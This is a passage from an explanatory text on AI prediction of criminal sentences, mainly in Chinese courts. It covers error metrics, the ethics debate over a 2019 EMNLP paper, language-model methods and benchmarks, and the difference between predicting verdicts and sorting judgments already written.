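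Prison terms are still hard to predict seven years after these results. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to look up statutes, earlier cases and sentencing guidelines as it reasons. The model chose the correct prison-term band out of ten for 46.18 per cent of cases from CAIL2018, compared with 42.34 per cent for BERT.

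In one of their examples, a man in Hunan province cheated a buyer out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. He confessed, paid the money back and obtained the victim's forgiveness. A system that did not look up the local rules recommended one to two years. But under Hunan's guidelines, 50,000 yuan counts as a "huge" amount, for which the range starts at three years, and he received three years.

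*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) proves that no predictor can reach perfect relative accuracy when sentences include random variation, however many cases it learns from. The disagreement among the Second Circuit judges is an example of such variation.

### Measuring errors in proportion

An error of six months is serious for a one-year sentence and minor for a fifteen-year one. Chen and colleagues therefore compare logarithms instead of months. If the court's term is $y$ and the prediction is $\hat{y}$, the error is

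$$\delta = |\log(y + 1) - \log(\hat{y} + 1)|.$$

The difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the numbers, so $\delta$ depends roughly on the percentage error. If the model predicts 18 months when the true term is 12, $\delta$ is 0.38 (using natural logarithms). If it predicts 180 months when the true term is 120, $\delta$ is 0.40, so this five-year error counts about the same as the six-month one.

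The team used this error in training as well as in testing. If they had squared the error in months, as is common, a five-year mistake would have counted 100 times as much as a six-month one, and training would have mainly reduced errors on long prison terms. The logarithmic version worked better on every measure they tried, with the largest gain on the competition's official score, which is based on the same $\delta$.

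Zhong and colleagues score predictions in steps. A prediction earns 1 point if $\delta$ is at most 0.2, 0.8 points if it is above 0.2 but at most 0.4, and so on down to zero when $\delta$ is above 1. The two examples fall on either side of the 0.4 threshold, so predicting 18 months when the actual term is 12 earns 0.8 points, and predicting 180 when it is 120 earns 0.6. The table lists the predictions, in whole months, that earn each score.

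| Court's term | Full point | At least 0.8 points | Any points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 to 14 | 8 to 18 | 4 to 34 |
| 36 months | 30 to 44 | 24 to 54 | 13 to 99 |
| 120 months | 99 to 146 | 81 to 179 | 44 to 327 |

For a ten-year sentence, predictions of twenty years and five years both earn 0.4 points. Scoring ten years too many the same as five years too few is hard to defend if a court might act on the prediction.

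On this scale, with the average multiplied by 100, the model scored 76.48 for individual charges and 75.74 for totals. The best team in the 2018 competition had scored 77.70 on different cases. Most of the model's predictions were off by more than 20 per cent, so a score of 76 does not indicate high accuracy.

Measuring error as a proportion of the sentence makes sense for comparing models, since judges also have more room to disagree about long sentences. But defendants serve their sentences in months, so a court considering such a tool would also need to know the typical error in months, with overestimates and underestimates reported separately.

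Researchers still use the logarithmic error. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a version without steps from LawBench, a set of tests for language models on Chinese law. This version divides the average $\delta$ by the logarithm of 216 and subtracts the result from 1. Both of the 50 per cent errors above would score about 0.93, and predicting twenty years when the actual term was ten would still score 0.87. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) uses a measure with almost the same name that takes the logarithm of the gap in months, so the five-year error counts about twice as much as the six-month one. Two "log distance" scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

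### An anonymous check on the judge

Chen and colleagues included a section on ethics, which the conference did not require. They warned that a model might learn past discrimination by race, social class or age, and that it might fail on new kinds of crime. Small details, such as the amount stolen or the quantity of drugs, can greatly change a sentence, and neural networks handle such numbers badly. A mistake could mean that people spend "years of their lives in prison" or that someone dangerous is released.

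To keep judges from relying too much on the model, they recommended using it only in the "Review Phase", when other judges check the presiding judge's decision. The model would serve as "one anonymous checker" among them. The presiding judge would therefore decide before seeing the model's prediction, which avoids the most direct form of anchoring, although the prediction could still influence the reviewers.

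The test results suggest that the model would not have been a very useful checker. If it had flagged every case where its total differed from the judge's by more than 20 per cent, it would have flagged about 60 per cent of the test cases. Some of those sentences may have been wrong, but many flags would have come from the model's own errors or from facts it had not been given. Reviewing judges would probably learn to ignore it. A higher threshold would produce fewer flags but catch only extreme sentences.

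A review tool could instead look for legal errors. *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests models on judgments that researchers have altered to include mistakes, such as a prison term outside the statutory limits or one that ignores a relevant sentencing factor. A term above the legal maximum is wrong whatever other courts usually do, so a reviewer can check the tool's warning by reading the statute.

### Complaints about the data

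The paper "caused indignation online", according to *Highlights of EMNLP 2019, Ethics in NLP vol. 2, AI and Journalism*, a newsletter published soon after the conference. Three researchers at the University of Melbourne wrote the first detailed critique, *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020). They used the paper as a case study for deciding what research is acceptable, and stressed that they did not want to shame its authors. They found "a level of ethical naivety and insensitivity" in the paper, but did not say outright that the conference should have rejected it.

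Much of their critique concerns the dataset, which leaves out defendants' first names but keeps surnames, places and other names. A surname and a location may be enough to identify someone who lives in a thinly populated area or belongs to an ethnic minority. The records also contain personal details about victims. Leins and colleagues worried about how long such information lasts. They mentioned Pierre Vinken, a businessman known to language researchers worldwide because his name appears in a standard collection of annotated newspaper text, and it would be much worse to become known this way for a criminal conviction.

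Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) gave the main reply in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*. They pointed out that the judgments were already public, so any threat to the defendants' privacy came from the court's website. They added that public judgments also protect defendants by letting outsiders see how the state uses its power to punish. They saw no reason to hold researchers in other countries to strict privacy rules like those of the European Union and Australia, because such rules are unusual worldwide.

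That is a good answer to the claim that nobody should read or study these judgments, but a less convincing reason to leave the names in. If a court later corrects or removes a judgment, the copies researchers have already downloaded won't change. Removing the names would also do little harm to the model's predictions, and might even improve them, since Chen and colleagues list names among the things that can disturb them.

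Leins and colleagues also objected that the paper mentions no ethics review. A review would be easy to add. Involving the legal authorities could have clarified what the model was for, but would not have settled whether that purpose was good.

Another objection was that a court might overturn a conviction while the dataset went on presenting the person as guilty. Both sides seem to have misunderstood where the cases came from. Chen and colleagues describe their data as published records "from the Supreme People's Court", but the Court's website publishes judgments from courts across the country. Leins and colleagues took the phrase to mean the Court's own rulings, which nobody can appeal. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras made the same assumption and concluded that there was practically no chance that a case would reopen and the dataset would then influence the judge. Because defendants can appeal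 against first-instance judgments, the objection is stronger than Leins and colleagues realised. Researchers could deal with it in a better dataset by linking each judgment to any appeal or retrial and removing convictions that did not stand.

Bias is harder to fix because measuring it requires the kinds of details that anonymisation removes, such as each defendant's sex, ethnicity or home region. A team could store these details separately and use them only for testing. Chen and colleagues mentioned the danger of discrimination but did not measure it. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that any unfairness arose in the court, not when its judgments were converted into data. That is true of the dataset, but a model trained on it can pass the unfairness on to new defendants.

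### Academic freedom and the burden of proof

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras had a stake in the argument because both had worked on the 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights. Leins and colleagues had judged that study less harshly because its purpose was closer to the "social good". Tsarapatsanis and Aletras mainly argued that the critics had failed to weigh academic freedom.

They proposed that conferences presume in favour of the research unless an objector shows a real and significant risk. One reason is that free research usually brings more knowledge and so benefits the public. Another is that blocking someone's work because of what others might do with it fails to respect the researcher, regardless of the research's benefits. They also warned against "moralism", meaning demanding more of researchers than following the law and meeting minimal ethical norms such as not harming others.

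Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that Leins and colleagues had offered no evidence that the Chinese authorities seriously intended to use such a model, and so had not shown a real risk. They called the danger "almost completely theoretical", but added that they were not experts on China and might be wrong.

They do seem to have been wrong on this point. Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai and Jiangsu now receive predicted sentences, and Chen, Li and colleagues write that methods for predicting articles of law and charges already help judges in practice. There were already signs of this in 2019, when Chen and colleagues recommended a use in court. An employee of the Supreme People's Court had also co-written the paper on CAIL2018. But no court is known to have used Chen and colleagues' own model.

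By Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's own test, a conference now has good reason to ask hard questions about such a paper, but that doesn't mean it should reject the paper. A court system with millions of judgments can build a prediction tool without EMNLP's help. If it does, defence lawyers and critics can use published research to challenge the tool, such as the finding that the best model of 2019 came within 20 per cent of the total sentence only 40 per cent of the time.

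### Whether liberty should depend on a model

Leins and colleagues objected most fundamentally to the model's intended use. They asked how much weight judges should give a prediction, even one used only as information. They argued that decisions about freedom may need more consideration than an algorithm can give, so perhaps courts should not use algorithms for them at all.

They drew on Helen Nissenbaum's warnings from the 1990s about computers and accountability. She warned that no one is clearly responsible for a system when many people build it, that bugs are inevitable, that people like to blame the computer, and that developers are reluctant to take responsibility for what they have made.

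No improvement to the dataset would answer this objection. Even if a model used perfectly anonymised data and came within 20 per cent of the court's sentence in 95 per cent of cases, a defendant who got an unusually long sentence on its advice couldn't cross-examine it, and the judge could say that the figure was normal. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras don't answer the objection either, because they defend the freedom to do the research, not the use of its results in court.

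*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) took the objection further. It deals mainly with common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges make law as well as apply it, because their decisions become precedents that other judges must follow in similar cases. Sometimes a judge has to reinterpret older decisions because society has changed, which takes moral and political judgment. A model is badly suited to this part of the job because it is trained on past decisions.

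This argument has less force for prison terms in China. Past cases do not bind judges in civil-law countries, and a judge who chooses between eight and ten months for a theft is not making new law. But if judges follow a model and their sentences become training data for the next model, past practice could still turn into a rule that no legislature or court adopted.

Valvoda and colleagues also describe risks that apply in any legal system. They distinguish technical problems that better models might solve, such as a model's inability to explain a decision, from problems inherent in automation. With automation, fewer people would have a say in each case, which concentrates power, and no one would be clearly responsible. The system would also be more fragile. A bad judge harms the defendants in one courtroom, and other judges can correct the mistakes, but a fault in a shared model affects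 every court that uses it. Valvoda and colleagues therefore want to keep a diversity of decision-makers, human or machine.

This conflicts with the main argument for prediction, because disagreement among judges makes sentences a matter of luck but also prevents one mistaken view from deciding every case.

### The case for modelling judges

Valvoda and colleagues also see large benefits in legal technology. It could make advice cheaper and faster, make decisions in similar cases more consistent, and help people cope with the growing volume of law. They even suggest that refusing to use it could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment. But they would rather see researchers model lawyers. A lawyer's job is to persuade on behalf of one client, so success is easier to measure and a faulty tool does less damage. They suggest training models on the arguments of both sides,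 which would let a lawyer estimate how likely a particular argument is to succeed.

Modelling judges is still worthwhile, as long as the model is used to describe their decisions rather than make them. People can recognise an unusual sentence only if they have some idea of the usual one. A model can estimate the usual sentence with far less work than having fifty judges read the same file, and researchers need an estimate like this to test whether courts treat similar defendants alike.

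A public model could also help defendants without lawyers decide how to plead. Prosecutors and experienced lawyers know roughly what sentence a local court gives for a certain offence, but these defendants usually don't. Chen and colleagues' model was not accurate enough for this.

This argument supports giving predictions to defendants, researchers and the public at least as much as giving them to judges. It also depends on researchers being free to publish, so it fits better with Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's position than with a ban on the topic.

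### What conferences changed

Leins and colleagues didn't think a conference was necessarily the right body to decide such questions. They compared the case with that of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before publishing. No comparable authority exists for language research, and they doubted that the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper. They recommended that papers with new datasets describe where the data come from and whom they could affect, and suggested a risk assessment for code and models.

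The 2019 EMNLP call for papers covered matters such as anonymity, originality and duplicate submissions, but gave reviewers no rule on harm to people outside the field. For 2020 the conference told authors to discuss any ethical issues in their papers and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. The ACL also adopted a general code of ethics for computing, and its 2020 conference had an ethics track, in which Leins and colleagues published their critique.

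Two of the three critics then helped write *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021), which proposed a more concrete tool, a checklist for the responsible use of data. It became one of the models for the checklist that authors now complete. The current version has 23 questions, including two that would have applied directly to Chen and colleagues: whether the authors discussed potential risks, and what they did to find and protect information that identifies people.

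The questions about consent and ethics review might not have helped. They come under a heading about annotators and human subjects, and authors who answer "no" to that heading can skip them. A team that downloads published judgments could reasonably say it did no research with human subjects.

Many authors do not take the questions very seriously either. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the question about risks. About one in six of those who had to explain a "no" to that question left the explanation blank.

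Seven years after the dispute began, Chen, Li and colleagues wrote an ethics section about releasing their code publicly and using AI assistants to polish their English. It does not mention defendants, bias or the danger that judges will rely too much on the model. The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues had at least raised all three.

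## Language models asked for a charge and a sentence

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of documents. To get a prediction, a researcher writes a prompt with the facts of the case and an instruction, for example to name the charge and the prison term in months. The model needs no training on labelled judgments, and the researcher can add to the prompt anything that might help, such as a statute or a few similar cases. The model can also write out reasons, which the classifiers trained on CAIL2018 could not.

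The first attempts went badly. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on cases from CAIL2018. The better one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose the right charge out of 42 in 49.65 per cent of cases, compared with 89.10 per cent for BERT, which had been trained on the task. For prison terms, divided into ten bands, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 1.02 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 10 per cent, so ignorance of sentencing can't be the main explanation. The model probably had trouble with the answer format, since a band's number means nothing by itself.

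### A small model proposes, a large one chooses

Wu and colleagues therefore divided the work between the two kinds of model. The language model first shortens the facts to three parts: the defendant's state of mind, what the defendant did and what resulted, and later circumstances that affect the punishment, such as surrender. The team prepared 4,000 past cases the same way.

BERT then reads the original facts and proposes the three most likely charges. For each of them, a search program finds the past case with that charge that most resembles the new one. It turns each shortened description into a vector $h$ and computes the cosine similarity:

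$$s(D_1, D_2) = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\|h_1\|\,\|h_2\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The final prompt gives the language model the new case, the three candidate charges and one precedent for each, and tells it to compare them and choose. The system does this for the law article, then the charge, then the prison term, adding its earlier answers to the prompt each time.

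In one of the team's examples, a defendant rented cars from other people and sold them. The facts mention a contract, and BERT alone predicted contract fraud, which is a separate offence in China. The combined system compared the precedents and correctly chose ordinary fraud, because the contract was only a way to get the cars.

On CAIL2018, the combination reached 94.99 per cent accuracy for charges and 48.72 per cent for prison terms, compared with 89.10 and 40.00 per cent for BERT alone. Removing the precedents from the prompt lowered accuracy to 85.03 per cent for charges and 32.31 per cent for terms, and removing the candidates lowered it to 72.79 and 26.53 per cent.

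The CAIL2018 judgments come from a public website, so a language model might have been trained on them. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues collected 1,698 newer cases, called CJO22, from after the model's training data ended. The system scored 94.18 per cent for charges and 43.52 per cent for prison terms on these cases, again well ahead of BERT, so memorised judgments do not explain the improvement.

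But the improvement seems to depend on the language model. When Chen, Li and colleagues reran the method with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it predicted the right prison-term band for only 27.53 per cent of CAIL2018 cases and 27.92 per cent of CJO22 cases. BERT alone did better on both datasets in the same comparison.

### Starting point, baseline, adjustments

A system that picks one of ten bands skips the steps a Chinese judge follows to set a prison term. Under the national guideline behind the scooter example, the judge first sets a baseline by taking a starting point for the basic offence and adding time for further harm, then makes the percentage adjustments. The version of the guideline in force since July 2021 covers 23 common offences, including intentional injury, as Luo (2021) reported for the news agency Xinhua.

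Suppose a man joins a friend in a fight and plays the lesser part. One victim is seriously injured and another slightly. The man later surrenders and compensates both victims, and they forgive him. The guideline sets a starting point of three to five years for seriously injuring one person. It takes off 20 to 50 per cent for an accessory, up to 40 per cent for surrender, and up to 40 per cent for compensation with forgiveness. The judge's choices within these ranges are invented for this example.

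| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | chosen between 36 and 60 months | 54 months |
| Baseline | 6 months more for the second victim | 60 months |
| Accessory | 20 per cent off | 48 months |
| Surrender and compensation | 15 + 10 = 25 per cent off | 36 months |

The judge first applies factors that concern the offence itself, such as the man's lesser part in it, and then adds up the percentages for the others. If the judge had instead added up all three and taken 45 per cent off the baseline, the result would have been 33 months. After applying the factors in the correct order, the judge may still move the result by up to 20 per cent in either direction, so any term from about 29 to 43 months would follow the method.

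*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, by Jin, Zheng and Guo, turns this procedure into a formula for intentional injury. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\hat{y} = S\left[(a + x)\prod_i (1 + p_i z_i)\left(1 + \sum_j q_j v_j + \eta\right)\right].$$

Here $a$ is the starting point and $x$ is the time added for further victims. Each $z_i$ or $v_j$ is 1 if a circumstance applies and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the corresponding percentages, written as decimals. The term $\eta$ covers everything else, and $S$ keeps the result within the legal range. For the man in the fight, $p$ is −0.20 for being an accessory, the two values of $q$ are −0.15 and −0.10, and $\eta$ is zero.

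The language model is used here only to extract 82 features from each of 4,305 judgments, together with simple search patterns. The formula then predicts the sentence from these features. After each case, the program compares its prediction with the court's sentence and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, which lets it follow gradual changes in sentencing practice.

Jin and colleagues measure accuracy as 100 per cent minus the average percentage error. The formula beat all six standard methods they tried, such as linear regression and random forests, by 3.98 per cent for serious injuries and 1.3 per cent for minor ones. From how much sentences vary between cases with the same features, they also estimated that any such predictor could score at most 95.13 per cent for serious injuries and 83.61 per cent for minor ones. The limit is lower for minor injuries because the unexplained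 differences are a larger share of these shorter sentences. A predictor with more information could beat these limits, because Jin and colleagues treated every influence outside the 82 features as random.

These accuracy figures also benefit from inputs that include the court's own conclusions. The feature for self-defence, for example, records that the court legally classified the act as self-defence, which a lawyer seeking a prediction before the trial would have to guess. The formula also cannot predict less than 36 months for serious injuries, because the team set its lower limit at the statutory minimum. Chinese law lets a judge go below that minimum for accessories and for people who surrender. If the judge in the example had taken off 50 per cent in the last step, the man would have received 24 months, but the formula would still have predicted 36.

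Wang (2020), in *Empirical Test on the Standardization Level of Sentencing*, analysed 303,256 judgments for intentional injury and found that courts largely followed the formula's three steps, with starting points and baselines closely in line with the rules. Wang warned that if a rule is wrong, courts that follow it faithfully repeat the mistake, and that judges come to make less use of their own experience. In theft cases, Peng, in *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, a study of how courts apply the guideline, found that mitigating circumstances moved prison terms less than aggravating ones. Peng would reduce the influence of the amount stolen and replace the range of starting points with a single figure. A single starting point would remove one reason why judges disagree and one value that a model now has to guess.

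### Giving the model the law to read

A language model without the relevant law in its prompt must rely on what it retained from training. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested in LawBench whether adding the statute improves predictions. In one task, the model receives the facts of a CAIL2018 case, the correct charge and the number of the law article, and predicts the prison term. In a second task, it also receives the text of the article. Each task has 500 cases.

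Giving the models the text hardly helped. GPT-4, the best model overall at the time, scored 82.62 without it and 81.91 with it. ChatGPT fell from 78.75 to 76.84, and only some weaker models improved. On LawBench's logarithmic scale, GPT-4's 82.62 corresponds to an average error of a factor of about 2.5, like predicting 32 months for a defendant who received 12.

Fei and colleagues conclude that most models could not make good use of the article. Another reason may be that the article often contains too little detail. For a serious injury, it gives a range of three to ten years, which a model that has the correct charge may already have learned. The choice between four years and eight depends on the sentencing guidelines, local rules on amounts, and the habits of judges.

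The system that Chen, Li and colleagues built in 2026 can search these other texts too. It has access to 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 law books, 200 sentencing guidelines from provinces and cities, and 10.7 million criminal judgments. The language model, Qwen3-8B, first analyses the facts and lists the factors that bear on the sentence. When it needs a rule, it writes a search query and names the type of source. A search program returns the three best matches, and the model uses them to continue its reasoning. The model finally gives a specific term, which the researchers convert to a band for scoring.

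The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it produces several answers to each case and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward is

$$R = 0.8\,O + 0.2\,P,$$

where $O$ is 1 if the final band is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $P$ is a grade between 0 and 1 for the list of factors. A larger language model assigns the grade by checking whether the facts support each factor.

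The table shows how often each method chose the correct prison-term band, in per cent. The last five rows all use Qwen3-8B.

| Method | CAIL2018 | CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 42.05 | 33.16 |
| BERT | 42.34 | 33.57 |
| Direct answer | 11.38 | 15.14 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 20.57 | 22.67 |
| Retrieved texts in the prompt | 28.16 | 29.03 |
| Training on labelled cases | 41.84 | 37.63 |
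| Full system | 46.18 | 44.29 |

Reasoning and retrieval helped, but even with both, the language model did far worse than a program that counts words. Training on sentences from past cases helped most, probably because the usual sentence for a given theft depends on court practice, which a model can't work out from the statute alone. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 38.05 per cent on CAIL2018 when answering directly, so size can make up for some of the missing training.

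The full system beats word counting by only 4 points on CAIL2018, the dataset both had trained on, but by 11 on the newer cases in CJO22. Its search of several sources contributed to its lead on CJO22. At the last training stage where Chen, Li and colleagues compare the versions, the full system scored 38.40 per cent on CJO22 and a version that could search only statutes scored 35.10. Even the full system does poorly on uncommon bands, with a macro-F1 of about 28 on both datasets.

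Some researchers use several language-model agents instead of one. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) has them deliberate like a panel of judges, and AgentsCourt, a system from the same year, simulates the debate in court and adds legal texts. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses agents as lawyers to counter a bias towards guilt. Discussion may expose an argument that a single answer would have missed. But if all the agents run on the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several human judges.

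### How the models of 2026 do

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test on Chinese judgments, *ChJGBench*, published in November. They gave nine language models 1,022 criminal cases decided between 2019 and 2024 and asked each to write the court's reasoning and decision. The prompt included three worked examples but no retrieved guidelines or similar cases.

Eight of the nine models had F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.98 on charges. However, the input includes the section of the judgment that sets out what the prosecution alleged, so a model could copy the answer whenever the court convicted as charged. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the models would find the charge from the facts alone. Yang and colleagues' system reached 79.4 per cent on an even mix of charges, which is better evidence that rare offences are still difficult.

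For prison terms, Hu, Kong and colleagues measure how close the prediction $a$ is to the court's term $b$:

$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{\max(a, b)}$$

If the court gave 12 months, a prediction of 15 scores 0.80 and a prediction of 9 scores 0.75. For life imprisonment and the death penalty, a prediction is either right or wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 0.786, followed by Qwen3-Max (0.760), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.750) and GPT-5.4 (0.748). A model would average 0.786 if it predicted a little over 15 months for every 12-month sentence.

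These predictions are much better than GPT-4's in 2023, though the measures and cases differ. It is harder to say whether they are good, because Hu, Kong and colleagues compare only language models and give no score for a simple rule such as always predicting the median sentence for the charge. LegalOne, a model trained for legal work with only 8 billion parameters, scored 0.731, close to GPT-5.4's score. Some of the judgments may also have been in the models' training data. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 were no longer their makers' newest models when the results appeared, and none of the nine models could look up a provincial guideline, so better scores are probably already possible.

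The prison term is still much harder to predict than the charge. The 2023 system of Wu and colleagues got about 95 per cent of charges right and 49 per cent of terms on the same dataset, and the best system of 2026 is still below 50 per cent for terms. Part of the gap will remain because judges disagree with one another.

Most models in the 2026 test recognised almost perfectly whether a defendant had any mitigating circumstance, with scores around 0.97. They did worse at stating whether the defendant was a recidivist, where the best score was 0.753, and worse still at predicting the fine, where it was 0.611. The models can find a confession in the text, but they have more difficulty deciding how many months it should take off the sentence.

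Writing a whole judgment well is a different skill from predicting its outcome. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on magistrate-level tasks, using four language models as graders. Gemini 3 Pro again came first, with 6.97 out of 10. All 23 models averaged 4.39 on drafting criminal sentences.

### Do the reasons explain the number?

Unlike BERT, a language model can give a defendant a written explanation of the sentence, but that explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the prison term.

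In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, asking the language model to explain its choice lowered its accuracy on CAIL2018 from 94.99 to 85.37 per cent for charges and from 48.72 to 38.44 per cent for prison terms, although accuracy rose slightly for law articles. If a court used the more accurate version and then asked for an explanation separately, the reasons given would have played no part in the prediction. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, was nearly twice as accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning evidently influenced the answer, but this doesn't mean each factor it mentions had as much weight as it suggests.

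Chen, Li and colleagues' reward also doesn't test whether the factors a model lists led to its prison term. A grading model checks only whether the facts support those factors. An answer in the right band with no supported factors gets 0.8, and an answer in the wrong band with a perfect list gets 0.2. The grading is also imperfect, as the grading model's scores had a correlation of 0.587 with those of three legal experts, not far below the 0.637 among the experts themselves.

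In the Hunan timber fraud case, the system found the local threshold, named the confession and the victim's forgiveness, and correctly predicted three years. But even a good explanation like this may reveal little about how the term was calculated. A baseline of 42 months reduced by about 14 per cent gives three years, and so does a baseline of 48 months reduced by 25 per cent. The court's reasons, as Chen, Li and colleagues summarise them, do not give a baseline or any percentages. If most judgments leave these out, a model trained on them gets the result of the calculation but not the steps, so it can imitate the wording of the reasons without learning the arithmetic.

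The weights in Jin and colleagues' formula are harder to interpret than they look, though the formula seems to avoid the problem because its reasons are the calculation itself. To fit the formula, the team multiplies out the brackets and learns a separate weight for each product, such as surrender alone and surrender by an accessory. The method doesn't require these weights to be consistent, so it could learn that surrender takes 15 per cent off for most defendants and 5 per cent off for accessories, even though the original formula has a single percentage for both.

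A defence lawyer with access to a language model could test its explanation in a few minutes by changing the facts. Suppose the model predicts 36 months for the man in the fight and writes that surrender took off 15 per cent. Without the surrender, the calculation gives 48 months less 10 per cent, or about 43. If the lawyer deletes the surrender from the facts and the model still predicts 36, the explanation was wrong about how the model reached its prediction. The lawyer could not run this test with only a printout of the model's answer.

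Even an explanation that fails this test can be useful, because it contains legal claims that people can check. The lawyer in the timber case could look up whether 50,000 yuan is a "huge" amount in Hunan, and would see the mistake if the model had used another province's threshold. But the explanation would not show how many months the victim's forgiveness took off the sentence.

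## What changes when the model sees only what is known before the verdict

Most models built to predict judgments use the facts as a court wrote them down after deciding the case. A defendant choosing how to plead doesn't have that text. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* that such models therefore sort past judgments by outcome rather than predict court decisions. A lawyer can already find the outcome of a decided case by reading the judgment.

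In the battery thief's case, the court's description of the facts reveals much of the verdict. The judgment records that he wounded the victim with a knife to avoid capture, and that purpose turned the theft into a robbery. If he had told the court that he was cutting the battery's cables when the victim grabbed him and ran into the blade, the trial would have been about which account to believe. The judgment, written after the verdict, gives only one account and states his purpose as a fact.

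The facts also change as a case proceeds. Each side revises its account in reply to the other, and witnesses may change their accounts in court. The judge then leaves out facts that don't matter to the legal rule that decides the case. Medvedeva and McBride quote an earlier description of the result as a summary "tailored for consistency with the decision".

Part of the disagreement is about the word "prediction". In machine learning, it means any label a model assigns to a case it hasn't seen, even if the answer already exists, while lawyers use it only for decisions that have not yet been made. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) proposed separate terms for three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the text of a judgment. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by their result with the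 verdict removed from the text. Outcome forecasting means predicting the verdict using only documents that existed before the court decided. In these terms, the work on CAIL2018 is categorisation.

### Twelve papers out of 171

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023, 78 of them about Chinese courts. Only 12 used data suitable for predicting a decision, and 7 of those worked from text. Three more relied on private data that outsiders could not check.

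The 12 papers cover nine courts and report scores between 56 and 79 per cent. A system that read plaintiffs' claims in US class actions was 67 per cent accurate. Many of the other papers report more than 90 per cent, but the comparison is only suggestive because the papers cover different courts and address different questions.

Medvedeva and McBride accept training on old judgments, as long as the test uses documents from before the decision. They suggest that the most dependable test is to collect pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the courts to decide. They consider datasets such as CAIL2018 "of little or no assistance" for predicting future judgments.

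That is too harsh for some of the uses courts have in mind. A judge who has settled the facts and is about to set the prison term already knows what the fact description will contain, as does a colleague reviewing the sentence. Both want to know what sentences other courts have given on similar facts, and a model that sorts past judgments can help. Medvedeva and McBride oppose this use too, but mainly because they think judges should decide independently and not defer to machines. Their objection to the data matters most for a defendant deciding how to plead, or for a court that has to choose a procedure before the trial.

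### The same cases, described before and after

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights, makes a direct comparison possible. In some cases, it sends the government questions to answer and a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. The Court publishes these "communicated cases", often years before the judgment.

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues matched each summary with the facts section of the final judgment in the same case. They trained one version of each model on the summaries and another on the facts sections, using 1,806 cases decided up to the end of 2018. Both versions then predicted whether the Court had found at least one violation in each of 540 cases decided in 2019.

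One of the models, H-BERT (a variant of BERT for long documents), reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 with the facts from the judgments and 0.64 with the earlier summaries. It got about 43 of the 540 cases wrong with the judgments and about 189 wrong with the summaries.

The lower score, 0.64, is the average of two F1 scores, one for cases with a violation and one for cases without. When H-BERT predicted a violation from a summary, it was right 72 per cent of the time (precision), and it found 63 per cent of the actual violations (recall), which gives an F1 score of 0.67. For cases without a violation, the F1 score was 0.61. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 58 per cent of the cases, not far below the model's 65 per cent.

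The team repeated the experiment for other years. The table gives macro-F1 for H-BERT and for a simpler model that counts words and short phrases.

| Year of decision | H-BERT, judgment | H-BERT, summary | Phrase counts, judgment | Phrase counts, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
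| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The well-known scores of 0.92 and 0.64 have the widest gap in the table. In the three years before, H-BERT lost 16 to 18 points when it was given the summaries instead of the judgments. In 2020 it did slightly better with the summaries than with the judgments, because its score on the judgments fell sharply. The team compared the length, vocabulary and mix of countries with earlier years and found no explanation for the fall. The forecast scores changed much less from year to year, so about 0.65 is a fair estimate of what these models could do in advance.

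Length does not explain the gap. The facts sections are a little longer than the summaries, but when Medvedeva and colleagues cut them to the same length, the phrase-counting model scored 0.83 for 2019, slightly better than before. They conclude that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. The phrase-counting model also relied on longer phrases when it was given judgments, which may point to stock wording associated with one result or the other.

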